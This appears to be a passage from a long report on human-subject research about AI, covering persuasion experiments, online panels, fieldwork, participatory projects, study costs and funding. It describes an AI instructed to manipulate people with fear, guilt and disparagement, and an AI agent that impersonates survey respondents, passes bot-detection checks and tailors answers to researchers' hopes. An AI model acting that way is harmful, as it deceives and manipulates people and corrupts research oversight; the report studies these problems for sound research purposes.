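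Afterwards the researchers checked whether people had changed their minds and whether they would act. Participants could sign a petition, give up part of a bonus for a cause, stake money on their chosen fund or swap the bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and participants learned this at the end.

The AI was most effective on money, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. On policy, both versions changed more minds and won more petition signatures, but had no clear effect on donations. The AI was least effective on health, where the version given only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. This may be partly because the cards in the health experiments looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive.

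The researchers also used a language model to count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found them in 30.3% of the AI's replies when the AI was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with people changing their minds less, and disparaging other groups with people changing their minds more. These are only correlations, and the AI may have tried fear mainly on people who were already resisting.

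The language model's counts of tactics are also uncertain, because it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Still, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large, and it made little difference to the outcome. On this evidence, counting tactics in transcripts can't replace testing a model on people.

Results differed between at least two countries for all 12 combinations of subject and outcome. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most UK-US comparisons showed no clear difference. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, even though the experience strengthened their beliefs less.

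The study doesn't show that AI manipulates Indians more effectively than people in the other countries. The country tests compared how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much more often they did so with the AI than with the cards. The tests would show the same pattern if Indian participants were simply more willing to donate or sign.

The materials and bonuses differed too. Indian participants considered questions such as farm subsidy reform and chose between Indian funds. Adapting the questions was sensible, because British policies would have meant little to them, but it makes the countries harder to compare. The researchers recruited everyone through crowdworking platforms they don't name, and crowdworkers may differ from the general population in different ways in India and Britain.

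### What universities have done across borders

Academics have also tested persuasion in several countries. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, in which AI persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The large UK studies of persuasion also found that facts worked well, so the result seems to hold in at least these four countries. But the US, Canadian and Polish samples would all count as Western in the CHI audit, which classes every EU country as Western.

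Other academic researchers have studied what different people want from AI. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of individuals' feedback on language models, and examined how that feedback varies across cultures. The data can show that people prefer different answers, which is useful to developers, but the answers people prefer aren't necessarily safe.

Recruiting from more countries doesn't always make a sample more varied. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) tested ways of making people think before they consult a chatbot. It recruited 398 people from Canada, India, South Africa, the UK and the US through Prolific and described the sample as demographically diverse, but 97.5% of participants had an undergraduate degree. The experiment may show how graduates in these countries use AI, but it can't show much about people without degrees.

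### Companies and universities use the same panels

Recruiting online doesn't give universities an advantage, because anyone can pay for a panel. Prolific supplied participants for several university experiments in earlier sections and for the ICWSM audit by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, a company laboratory.

Panels can match a country's population on some characteristics and differ greatly from it on others. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) used a nationally representative American sample from Prolific to test whether people resist persuasion by a chatbot they think is Chinese. The 403 participants changed their minds about as much whether the researchers called the chatbot Chinese or American.

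Prolific matched the sample to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, but 53.1% of participants had a degree, compared with 36.8% of Americans. If education affects how people respond to an argument, a sample like this could give the wrong average despite being officially representative.

The problem may be worse outside the West. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), which compared Indian and American participants also recruited through Prolific, warns that Prolific operates mainly in the West, so its Indian members may know American culture better than most Indians do. Comparing the two groups could then understate the real difference between Indians and Americans.

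### Are the participants still people?

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that fills in surveys. It invents a person of a certain age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers and types them one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, simple questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. When one question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

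This could especially damage AI safety research. Suppose people catch 40% of a chatbot's errors and AI agents catch 90%. If one participant in ten is secretly an agent, the measured rate will be 45%, and human oversight will look better than it is. Westwood also found that the agent could guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it.

The evidence on how often AI actually answers online surveys is more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1% appeared to come from AI. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 16% of 400 responses did, although the lead author thinks these came from old-fashioned bots. In an earlier trial, the detection tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people.

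But Prolific paid for the study, employs its lead author and built the detection tool. Westwood, who declined to collaborate on the study, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't let them use the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so a researcher who accepts newer or less reliable participants might find more AI use.

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood's paper mixes up different threats. A person may ask a chatbot to help with one answer, or give an agent a link and let it complete a whole survey. It is harder for an agent to join a panel on its own, build a credible history and avoid the company's identity checks for months. Westwood tested an agent on surveys but not inside a working panel. The objection is fair, although one co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise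 it. But it does little to reduce concern about people using chatbots for individual answers. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

Researchers can catch some AI use by watching how people answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. Telling people not to use AI made less difference. Checking for pasted text can miss an AI agent that types its answers one key at a time.

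In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that software for spotting AI-written text works on simple cases but does little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole person. Combining several behavioural clues worked better, although a well-designed prompt can hide any one of them.

Dishonest participants may still be a bigger problem than AI. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and want the payment. Some buy accounts from approved workers. This is especially harmful to research across countries, because participants who lie about where they live end up in the wrong country's group.

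Attention checks don't guarantee good work either. All 188 Prolific workers who extracted data for the ICWSM audit passed theirs, but only 38% got everything right, and two authors had to correct the data from 216 papers by hand.

### The people panels miss

A university can avoid many of these problems by meeting its participants, as Middlebury College did in its supervised trial. Teachers know which pupils are in the class, and clinics know who their patients are. A stranger with a bought account can't easily join, though cheating is still possible.

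Face-to-face recruitment also reaches people whom panels rarely include. Panel members have a computer or smartphone, read well enough to complete surveys and are comfortable earning money online, so someone who has never used a chatbot is unlikely to be among them. AI also affects these people, for instance when a scammer phones them with a cloned voice or a hospital uses AI to decide who needs urgent care. A university team could find them through a library, a care home or a community group, and interview them in person.

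The best way to reach people abroad is probably to work with researchers who live there. At both CHI and FAccT, papers with authors from several countries were less likely to rely only on Western participants, although the difference was clearer at CHI. Academics tend to study the people around them, so a partner university in Nairobi or Dhaka brings access to local schools and clinics, and to people who can spot translated questions that make no sense.

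Academic publishing may discourage research on participants in the Global South. *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction* (Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions with 16 researchers who do this work. Some said that reviewers had treated their research as relevant only to poor countries, or had made them justify at length why their participants mattered. An ambitious doctoral student would have a good reason to choose a study in Ohio over one in Ghana if only the Ghanaian study had to prove its general relevance. The organisers partly sought out people who had received biased reviews, so the discussions don't show how common such reviews are.

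Companies can form local partnerships too, as Google did with schools in Sierra Leone. They also have users in most countries and can pay for ten national samples at once. Universities can add local contacts, a smaller advantage but one that is harder to buy. For example, a nurse or teacher who already trusts the researchers can introduce them to people who would never join a panel.

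## What do interviews, observation and participatory projects reveal that experiments miss?

Interviews and observation show what people do with an AI system once it becomes part of their job. In one American hospital, radiologists in three departments all looked at their AI tools' results, but only one department regularly used them. In an English pilot of AI note-taking, some doctors started talking in an exaggerated way so that the software would catch their words. University researchers did most of this fieldwork. Anthropic has had its own model interview tens of thousands of people, which produces far more answers but without observing them at work. Some companies and universities also run participatory projects, which give affected people a say in the research or the design, though often little power.

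### How interviews and observation become evidence

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of topics but follows up on whatever the person says. Suppose a nurse says she checks the AI's notes "when I can". A survey would record this as "sometimes". An interviewer can ask about her last shift and learn that she approves all the notes together at the end of the day because there is no time between patients.

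Researchers then code the transcripts. They give each relevant passage a short label, such as "approves notes in batches", group similar labels into themes, and look for cases that don't fit. Many stop recruiting at saturation, the point where new interviews no longer produce new themes. But they can reach saturation too early if they interview only similar people, such as twenty doctors who like the software and none who gave up on it.

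Sample size is a poor guide to the quality of an interview study. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) instead consider how much time researchers spend with people, whether the answers describe particular events in detail, and whether they are relevant. Coders should also work separately and compare results. When two coders in that study rated the specificity of answers on a five-point scale, they agreed exactly 53% of the time and to within one point 94% of the time, so even careful coding involves a fair amount of judgment.

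*Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (2025), a study of AI-written clinical notes, interviewed 20 clinicians. Ten of them joined a pilot and gave interviews before and after it, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the clinicians' memories of what they had expected.

Interviews capture only what people notice and are willing to admit, so ethnographers also watch people work. Good ethnographers take notes as they observe, compare different settings, and check what people say against what they do. People may behave better when someone is watching, but that is hard to keep up for most of a year.

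### Radiologists who looked at the AI's answer and ignored it

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months and more than 500 hours of fieldwork in a large US teaching hospital. The researchers studied 40 radiologists, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. One department used AI to look for lung cancer, another for breast cancer, and a third to estimate the age of children's bones from X-rays of the hand. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's. None of the tools explained its answers, and in every department the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most cases.

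The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements by zooming in on the spot the AI had marked, changing the contrast and looking at older scans. The AI had marked three spots that one doctor hadn't, and after checking them he accepted two and rejected one. When the AI's results failed to load for another doctor, she messaged and phoned a technician and worked on a different case while she waited.

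The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They each assessed over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient, and years of unexplained false alarms had convinced them that checking the marks wasn't worth the time. The bone-age radiologists looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed their minds.

The bone-age tool had done well in published tests, agreeing with radiologists on whether a child's bones were normal in over 95% of cases. At this hospital, its estimate of bone age roughly matched the radiologist's only about a third of the time. Both figures can be true, since two different bone ages can both be normal for the same child. The radiologists worked in whole years, from a textbook, and didn't know how to interpret an answer like "6 years 4 months". The developers' method could have shown which parts of the X-ray most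 influenced the estimate, but the hospital's version lacked this feature.

A log of clicks would have recorded both breast and lung radiologists opening the AI's results, and the hospital could truthfully have said that doctors and AI worked together in all three departments. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals don't engage with the AI's answer, the arrangement is close to automation. That is true if they accept the answer without thinking, but in most of their examples radiologists ignore it and still do all the work themselves.

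This is nearly the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found in experiments where students without feedback kept following an adviser that was always wrong. The radiologists were experts, had already committed to an opinion and were responsible for the patient. Students' willingness to follow AI may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced professionals will behave.

The researchers couldn't tell whether ignoring the AI harmed patients, because they didn't have full records of the patients' later outcomes. They also couldn't isolate what made the lung department different, since the departments had different tools, images and workloads. They suggest time pressure was one factor. An experiment could test this by giving some breast radiologists more time per patient, but without the fieldwork nobody would have had much reason to run it.

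### Doctors who talk to the software

More recent fieldwork covers language models. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell et al., 2026) examines a pilot of software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. The pilot ran in England's National Health Service from May to September 2025. The researchers interviewed 45 people, including doctors, secretaries, managers and vendors, and observed 16 hours of appointments at two general practices and two hospital clinics. They collected data from users before the pilot and again about a month later.

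Earlier studies had found that such software saved time. In a five-week trial in Pennsylvania that Cresswell cites, clinicians spent 8.2 minutes on notes instead of 10.3. In the English pilot, users reported little or no time saved, and the interviews help explain why. Doctors had to delete irrelevant detail and add things the AI had missed, such as drug doses, and secretaries did some of the reformatting. One family doctor needed five minutes to read the AI's account of a patient's previous appointment, compared with 20 seconds for the doctor's own brief notes. A trial that timed only the writing of notes would miss the secretaries' extra work and the slower reading at the next visit.

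The software also changed how doctors spoke. One described narrating the examination as if a ghost were in the room, and some worried they sounded "like a parrot". The researchers had independently written in their notes that a hospital clinician sometimes spoke mechanically to the patient and the software. Some doctors thought explaining their reasoning aloud was good practice, while others found it disruptive.

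Some of the riskiest behaviour involved workarounds. Before the pilot, many clinicians were already using separate AI tools informally and pasting the results into patients' records. During one observation, a clinician copied a patient's history, medicines and test results from the record into the AI tool. Testing the software's accuracy wouldn't reveal either practice, although both create a risk of pasting the wrong patient's details.

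Doctors were also responsible for correcting the draft notes, but in the new system they couldn't freely change the instructions that produced them, because the vendor and the health service had to approve every change. This safeguard is reasonable, but it meant doctors repeatedly corrected mistakes without being able to fix the cause themselves.

The time savings and losses are mostly the participants' own estimates, and a month may be too short for them to get used to new software. They also described themselves as confident with technology. None of them supported introducing the system everywhere yet, but most were cautiously hopeful about it.

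### Extra work for colleagues

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, a professor there, spent eight months studying a 200-person American technology company. The fieldwork ran from April to December 2025, according to a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026). Ye observed people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts in a university interview that they didn't start with a hypothesis about whether AI reduced work.

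The researchers found that using AI made work more intense. People took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running at once. They often enjoyed this at the time, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. A survey sent at the end of a single task might have recorded only the enjoyment.

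Other people also had to check the extra output. The researchers' article, available through the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes engineers reviewing and correcting colleagues' AI-assisted work and coaching them, on top of formal code review. An experiment that timed a single worker could record time saved by using AI but omit the time another engineer later spent fixing the result. A company that counted only formal reviews would also underestimate how much human oversight its use of AI required.

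The research is still in progress and covers one company. It doesn't compare that company with a similar one that didn't use AI, so it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused.

A smaller industry study also shows why a capable model may not be enough. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which robotics developers tried AI agents. Earlier tests had shown that a language model could do key steps of their tasks, but the developers didn't benefit from this when they worked with the agent. One issue was that the researchers had set up the agent to use some project information automatically, but developers had to call up its special skills themselves. The developers learned a lot between the two days, so a longer study might find a benefit.

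### When does participation give people power?

In participatory research, the people an AI system affects help choose the question, design the system or interpret the results. In a rigorous project, the researchers report who took part, which decisions participants could influence and what changed because of their answers. Holding many meetings isn't enough if the organisers had already made all the important decisions.

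*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) warns that companies can use participation to make a project look legitimate, or to get labour from people who gain little from it. One of its more hopeful examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that collected recordings from its community to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It kept control of the recordings, so it could refuse to give them to outside companies. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes consulting people from including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. It found that most participatory AI projects only consulted people.

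Projects in public agencies can give staff a larger role. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers and staff at a large Canadian child welfare agency explored how AI could help stop families from staying involved with the agency longer than necessary. Caseworkers there would know things about closing a case that a software company wouldn't. But parents and children have more at stake than the staff, and may disagree with caseworkers about when a case should be closed.

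The best-known company project is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public constitution did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its commercial models but later added a principle on disability rights from the project.

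OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, then set up an internal team to continue the work. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, and changed its published rules for model behaviour in response to some of their disagreements with those rules.

Both companies therefore changed something, whereas many consultations lead to no change. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and participants couldn't veto a release. This matters because, in Anthropic's own research on public opinion, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Universities can more easily let participants run the research, but they can't give participants power over a company's product.

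### The chatbot that interviewed 80,508 people

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude that interviews people by text. Anthropic (2025) tested it on 1,250 professionals from crowdworking platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafted the questions, and human researchers edited them. Claude then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards, it helped a researcher analyse the transcripts, which Anthropic published with the participants' consent.

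Most people were positive about AI, and 86% of the general group said it saved them time. But 69% of that group mentioned social stigma around using it at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and told no one about using it. An ethnographer observing the same office might have missed this for weeks.

People may not describe their own work accurately, though. In the interviews, 65% said they mainly worked with AI, and 35% said they mainly had it do tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the split was more even, at 47% and 49%. The comparison is rough because the interviews counted people and the records counted tasks, and many interviewees may have used other chatbots. Anthropic also acknowledges that crowdworkers may be unusually positive about AI, and that people may answer differently when an AI asks the questions.

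In December 2025 Anthropic invited all users of its Claude website and app to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in one week, in 70 languages. Claude asked everyone the same set of questions, adapted its follow-ups to their answers, and then sorted the answers into categories. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what being more productive would allow them to do, some said they wanted more time with their families. A fixed questionnaire could have missed this, although the follow-up question encourages people to name something beyond work.

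The huge sample can't correct for who chose to answer. Everyone who answered already used Claude, and people who had quit because it gave them bad advice were unlikely to see the invitation. Anthropic also acknowledges that asking about hopes before concerns may have made the answers more positive.

It is also unclear how good AI interviewers are. Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from each student. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they couldn't rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. They also discarded the AI's first four interviews because it had malfunctioned. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and typing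 probably kept them from doing their best. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI interviewers only as an additional option for short, focused, low-risk interviews.

Anthropic's project is closer to an open-ended survey with good follow-up questions than to a new form of social science, as Anthropic calls it. On a help page, Anthropic itself describes the Interviewer as a "research survey tool". The Interviewer can show how common a worry is among Claude users in dozens of languages, which no ethnographer could do. But it can't watch a radiologist dismiss the AI's marks or see a secretary reformat a doctor's notes, and the doctor might not think to mention the secretary. The methods would work well together. Fieldworkers could discover that doctors have started speaking differently, and an AI interviewer could then ask thousands of doctors whether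 they do the same.

### Who can get inside an organisation?

Ethnographers need an organisation's permission to study it, and one that expects to look bad can refuse. Those that agree are therefore likely to be more confident about how they use AI. Lebovitz and colleagues gave their hospital a false name, and Ye and Ranganathan didn't name their company. Anonymity makes it easier for an employer to agree and for staff to speak freely, but it prevents other researchers from returning to check the findings. Even willing companies can be hard to study. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) notes that it is hard to observe software engineers in their everyday work, or to see how they reach decisions about design and code review.

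Universities have an advantage in hospitals and public agencies that already train students or work with academics, and university observers have no product to sell. An AI company would learn a lot by sending an observer to a customer's office, but the staff might hesitate to criticise the company's software in front of its observer.

None of the fieldwork described here took place inside a frontier lab, where an outsider could see unreleased models and arguments about safety. Labs have strong commercial reasons to keep outsiders out or to insist on approving the final text. Social scientists on a lab's staff are already inside, and Anthropic has used its Interviewer to study its own engineers, but the employer can decide what they publish. Anthropic has also let outside researchers analyse Claude conversations and publish inconvenient findings, but those conversations wouldn't show managers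 deciding in a meeting to skip a safety check.

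## What do large human studies cost, and who can pay for them?

A simple online experiment can cost less than £1,000 in payments to participants, which most universities can afford. An experiment as big as the largest persuasion study would cost several hundred thousand pounds, and a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work for eight weeks cost $1.9 million. AI companies, governments and some philanthropists can pay for studies that large, but most academics can't with an ordinary grant, and US funding for social science has fallen sharply. Long trials also need skilled staff, who may be harder to find than money, and new models come out before the results are available.

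### Why samples grow

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot changes opinions on a 100-point scale. People's opinions differ widely to begin with, so two randomly chosen groups will have slightly different averages even if the chatbot does nothing. The groups have to be large enough for this chance difference to be small compared with the effect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

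n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions and δ is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance, which produces a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists, which is called its power.

If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a 2-point shift takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group. Halving the shift quadruples the sample, because the formula divides by the square of the shift. The last column of this table is based on paying each person £4 for 20 minutes, at £12 an hour.

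| Shift to detect | People per group | Pay for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | £784 |
| 5 points | 392 | £3,136 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | £19,600 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | £78,400 |

A persuasive chatbot typically moves opinions by about 10 points, so showing that it works is cheap. Finding out what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another costs much more, because those differences are smaller. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the arguments added 0.43 points. Under the same assumptions, detecting an effect that small would take about 53,000 people per group.

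Comparing many models also requires a much larger sample. Testing 19 models against one control group, with 2,450 people in each group, takes 49,000 people. Comparing the models with each other as well involves 171 pairs, and several would look different by chance. The simplest correction is a much stricter threshold for significance, which multiplies the number of people needed per group by about two and a half.

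Researchers may also want to test for an interaction, which means that one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a factual prompt might help a new model more than an old one. Testing for this requires four groups, and each adds its own random error. Detecting a 2-point difference between the two effects takes 19,600 people, four times as many as detecting a simple 2-point effect. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 78,400, slightly more than took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

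Researchers can lower costs by recruiting fewer people. Hackenburg and colleagues asked for people's opinions beforehand and adjusted for them, which removes much of the random variation. If the opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 64%, from 2,450 to 882 per group. Researchers can also use the same people more than once, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations.

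Researchers don't always start from the formula. The team that tested AI against expert humans recruited as many people as Prolific, the timetable and the budget allowed. Hackenburg and colleagues also needed 56,283 conversations as training data.

In school trials, researchers often assign whole classrooms because it is hard to give half a class an AI tutor and keep it from the other half. Students in a class share a teacher, so 25 students from one class provide less information than 25 from different classes. Researchers therefore need a larger sample, and they multiply its size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per class and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes.

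With 25 students per class and ρ at 0.15, the design effect is 4.6. A trial that needed 392 students per group with individual assignment would need about 1,800 per group, or 72 classes, if it assigned whole classes instead. Adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce that number a lot. But adding students to the same classes helps little, so researchers have to persuade more teachers and schools to take part.

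### From people to pounds

Hackenburg and colleagues' study had roughly 77,000 participants. Paying that many people £12 an hour for 20 minutes would cost about £308,000, though the study's actual bill may have been different. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the platform adds a fee of 33.3% for universities and nonprofits and 42.857% for companies. The total would be about £411,000 for a university and £440,000 for a company, excluding staff, the cost of running the models, and tax on the fee.

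Researchers could pay participants less. Prolific recommends at least £9 an hour and allows as little as £6, which would halve the payments. But Prolific also says that fair pay leads to better data, and the savings would come at the participants' expense.

Experts cost far more than ordinary online workers. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, random online workers earned £12 an hour, the best performers from the tournament £24, elite debaters £30 and professional canvassers £140. The four best persuaders in most groups also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The canvassers held about 2,000 conversations, typically lasting 10 to 14 minutes. That comes to about 400 hours, or £56,000 at their hourly rate, excluding any time spent waiting for a partner. Online workers would have cost less than £5,000 for the same hours.

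### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial to find out whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR by one of the trial's organisers. But good written answers may not be enough to help someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

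*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, in which participants worked on five tasks without human guidance. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

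The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI tools for the comparison group and kept the two groups in separate rooms. Only four people in the comparison group (5%) later said they had used AI to study, a much smaller share than in Shen and Tamkin's online pilots. About 84% of participants attended at least 35 sessions, a very high rate for such a demanding study.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have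 helped a lot or slightly hurt.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had guessed 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as took part.

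The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't help beginners enormously, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all. It is also a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Still, it measured what beginners can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

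The total cost was $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants spent nearly 24,000 hours in the sessions, slightly less than the 77,000 people in the persuasion illustration would spend in total. But an online experiment doesn't need a laboratory, safety officers or someone to collect samples every day.

### Is money the main obstacle?

In the METR essay, an organiser of the trial argues that the main shortage is of talented people, especially operations staff who can keep a complicated study running every day. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, including designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. The organiser also points out that written biology tests can cost as much as the trial. One cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million.

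This first-hand account is useful, but the essay also advertises jobs at Active Site, and the trial was already funded. Researchers who had failed to get a grant would probably put money first. The two problems also overlap, because good operations staff cost money. Universities may find it particularly hard to keep them, since a grant usually pays for a few years and academics advance more by writing papers than by running a laboratory schedule.

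The next trials may be harder still. According to the essay, researchers also need to test whether AI helps teams of experts with new kinds of weapons. Experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before.

### Who pays?

A university department can afford small studies. The University of Amsterdam offers its psychologists about €1,000 per proposal to pay participants on Prolific, with a light review. At about £12 an hour, that pays for around 200 people for 20 minutes each, enough to detect a 10-point shift but not a 2-point one. Proposals must come from at least three colleagues in two research groups, which also encourages researchers to share their money.

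A typical grant can't easily cover a large study. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, with an average award of $260,362, according to Monmouth University. The £411,000 in the persuasion illustration is about $550,000, roughly twice that average, and a grant has to cover salaries and overheads too. The average could be a yearly figure, though, because NSF also reports award sizes divided by the length of the grant.

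American social scientists are also losing much of this money. The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 56.9% for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress kept NSF's research account at its 2024 level and said that no directorate should lose more than 5%. But Widder (2026) calculates in *IMHO* that NSF's social science directorate lost 40% between 2024 and 2026. By late June 2026 the agency had made about half as many awards as it had a year earlier, as Eos (2026) also reports. The computing directorate, which funds AI research, had made 474 grants at one point in fiscal 2026, compared with an average of 838 by the same point in 2021–24, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU).

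NSF now plans to close the social science directorate. Scientific American reports that the agency intends to keep grants that fit the administration's priorities, including some in behavioural and cognitive science. An experiment on whether people notice an AI's mistakes might qualify more easily than a year-long observational study in a hospital. In August, The Transmitter's *Future unclear for U.S. federal funding of cognitive science* (2026) reported that NSF had issued no new calls for proposals for the directorate and hadn't replaced departing programme officers.

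Researchers sued in November to stop the NSF from closing its social science directorate (Spitalniak, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*, 2026). The directorate provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). Unless the lawsuit succeeds or other funders step in, American universities will keep their social scientists but have less money for their studies.

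Academics in Britain have a richer partner in AISI, which began as a taskforce that the government gave £100 million in 2023. Besides funding its own experiments, AISI has offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000, about the size of an average NSF award, for work on AI's effects on society. The *Levers* study also used Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

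Philanthropists can fund work that governments neglect, and they often decide faster. Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation both supported the Active Site trial. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced in 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research. But most of the topics it listed concerned the models, and researchers who study people compete with that work for money.

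AI companies seldom publish what their own human studies cost, though some have disclosed their grants to outside researchers. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million for research on controlling very capable AI, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. A rough calculation suggests that participants are cheap for a company. If the 10,101 people in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments had each spent 20 minutes at £12 an hour, paying them would have cost about £58,000, including Prolific's corporate fee. That is less than three months' pay for one AI research scientist at the average salary Klyman and colleagues report. If a company doesn't run such studies, the cost of participants is probably not the reason.

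### Trials that keep up with new models

Four frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. The AI group got access to two of them, GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results therefore reflect access to a changing set of models. Hong and colleagues didn't publish their results until February 2026.

Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. The METR essay proposes that they keep using quick tests for each release, while a separate team runs a long trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do. If regulators needed constant evidence, the team could recruit new participants continuously and give them each new model as it appeared.

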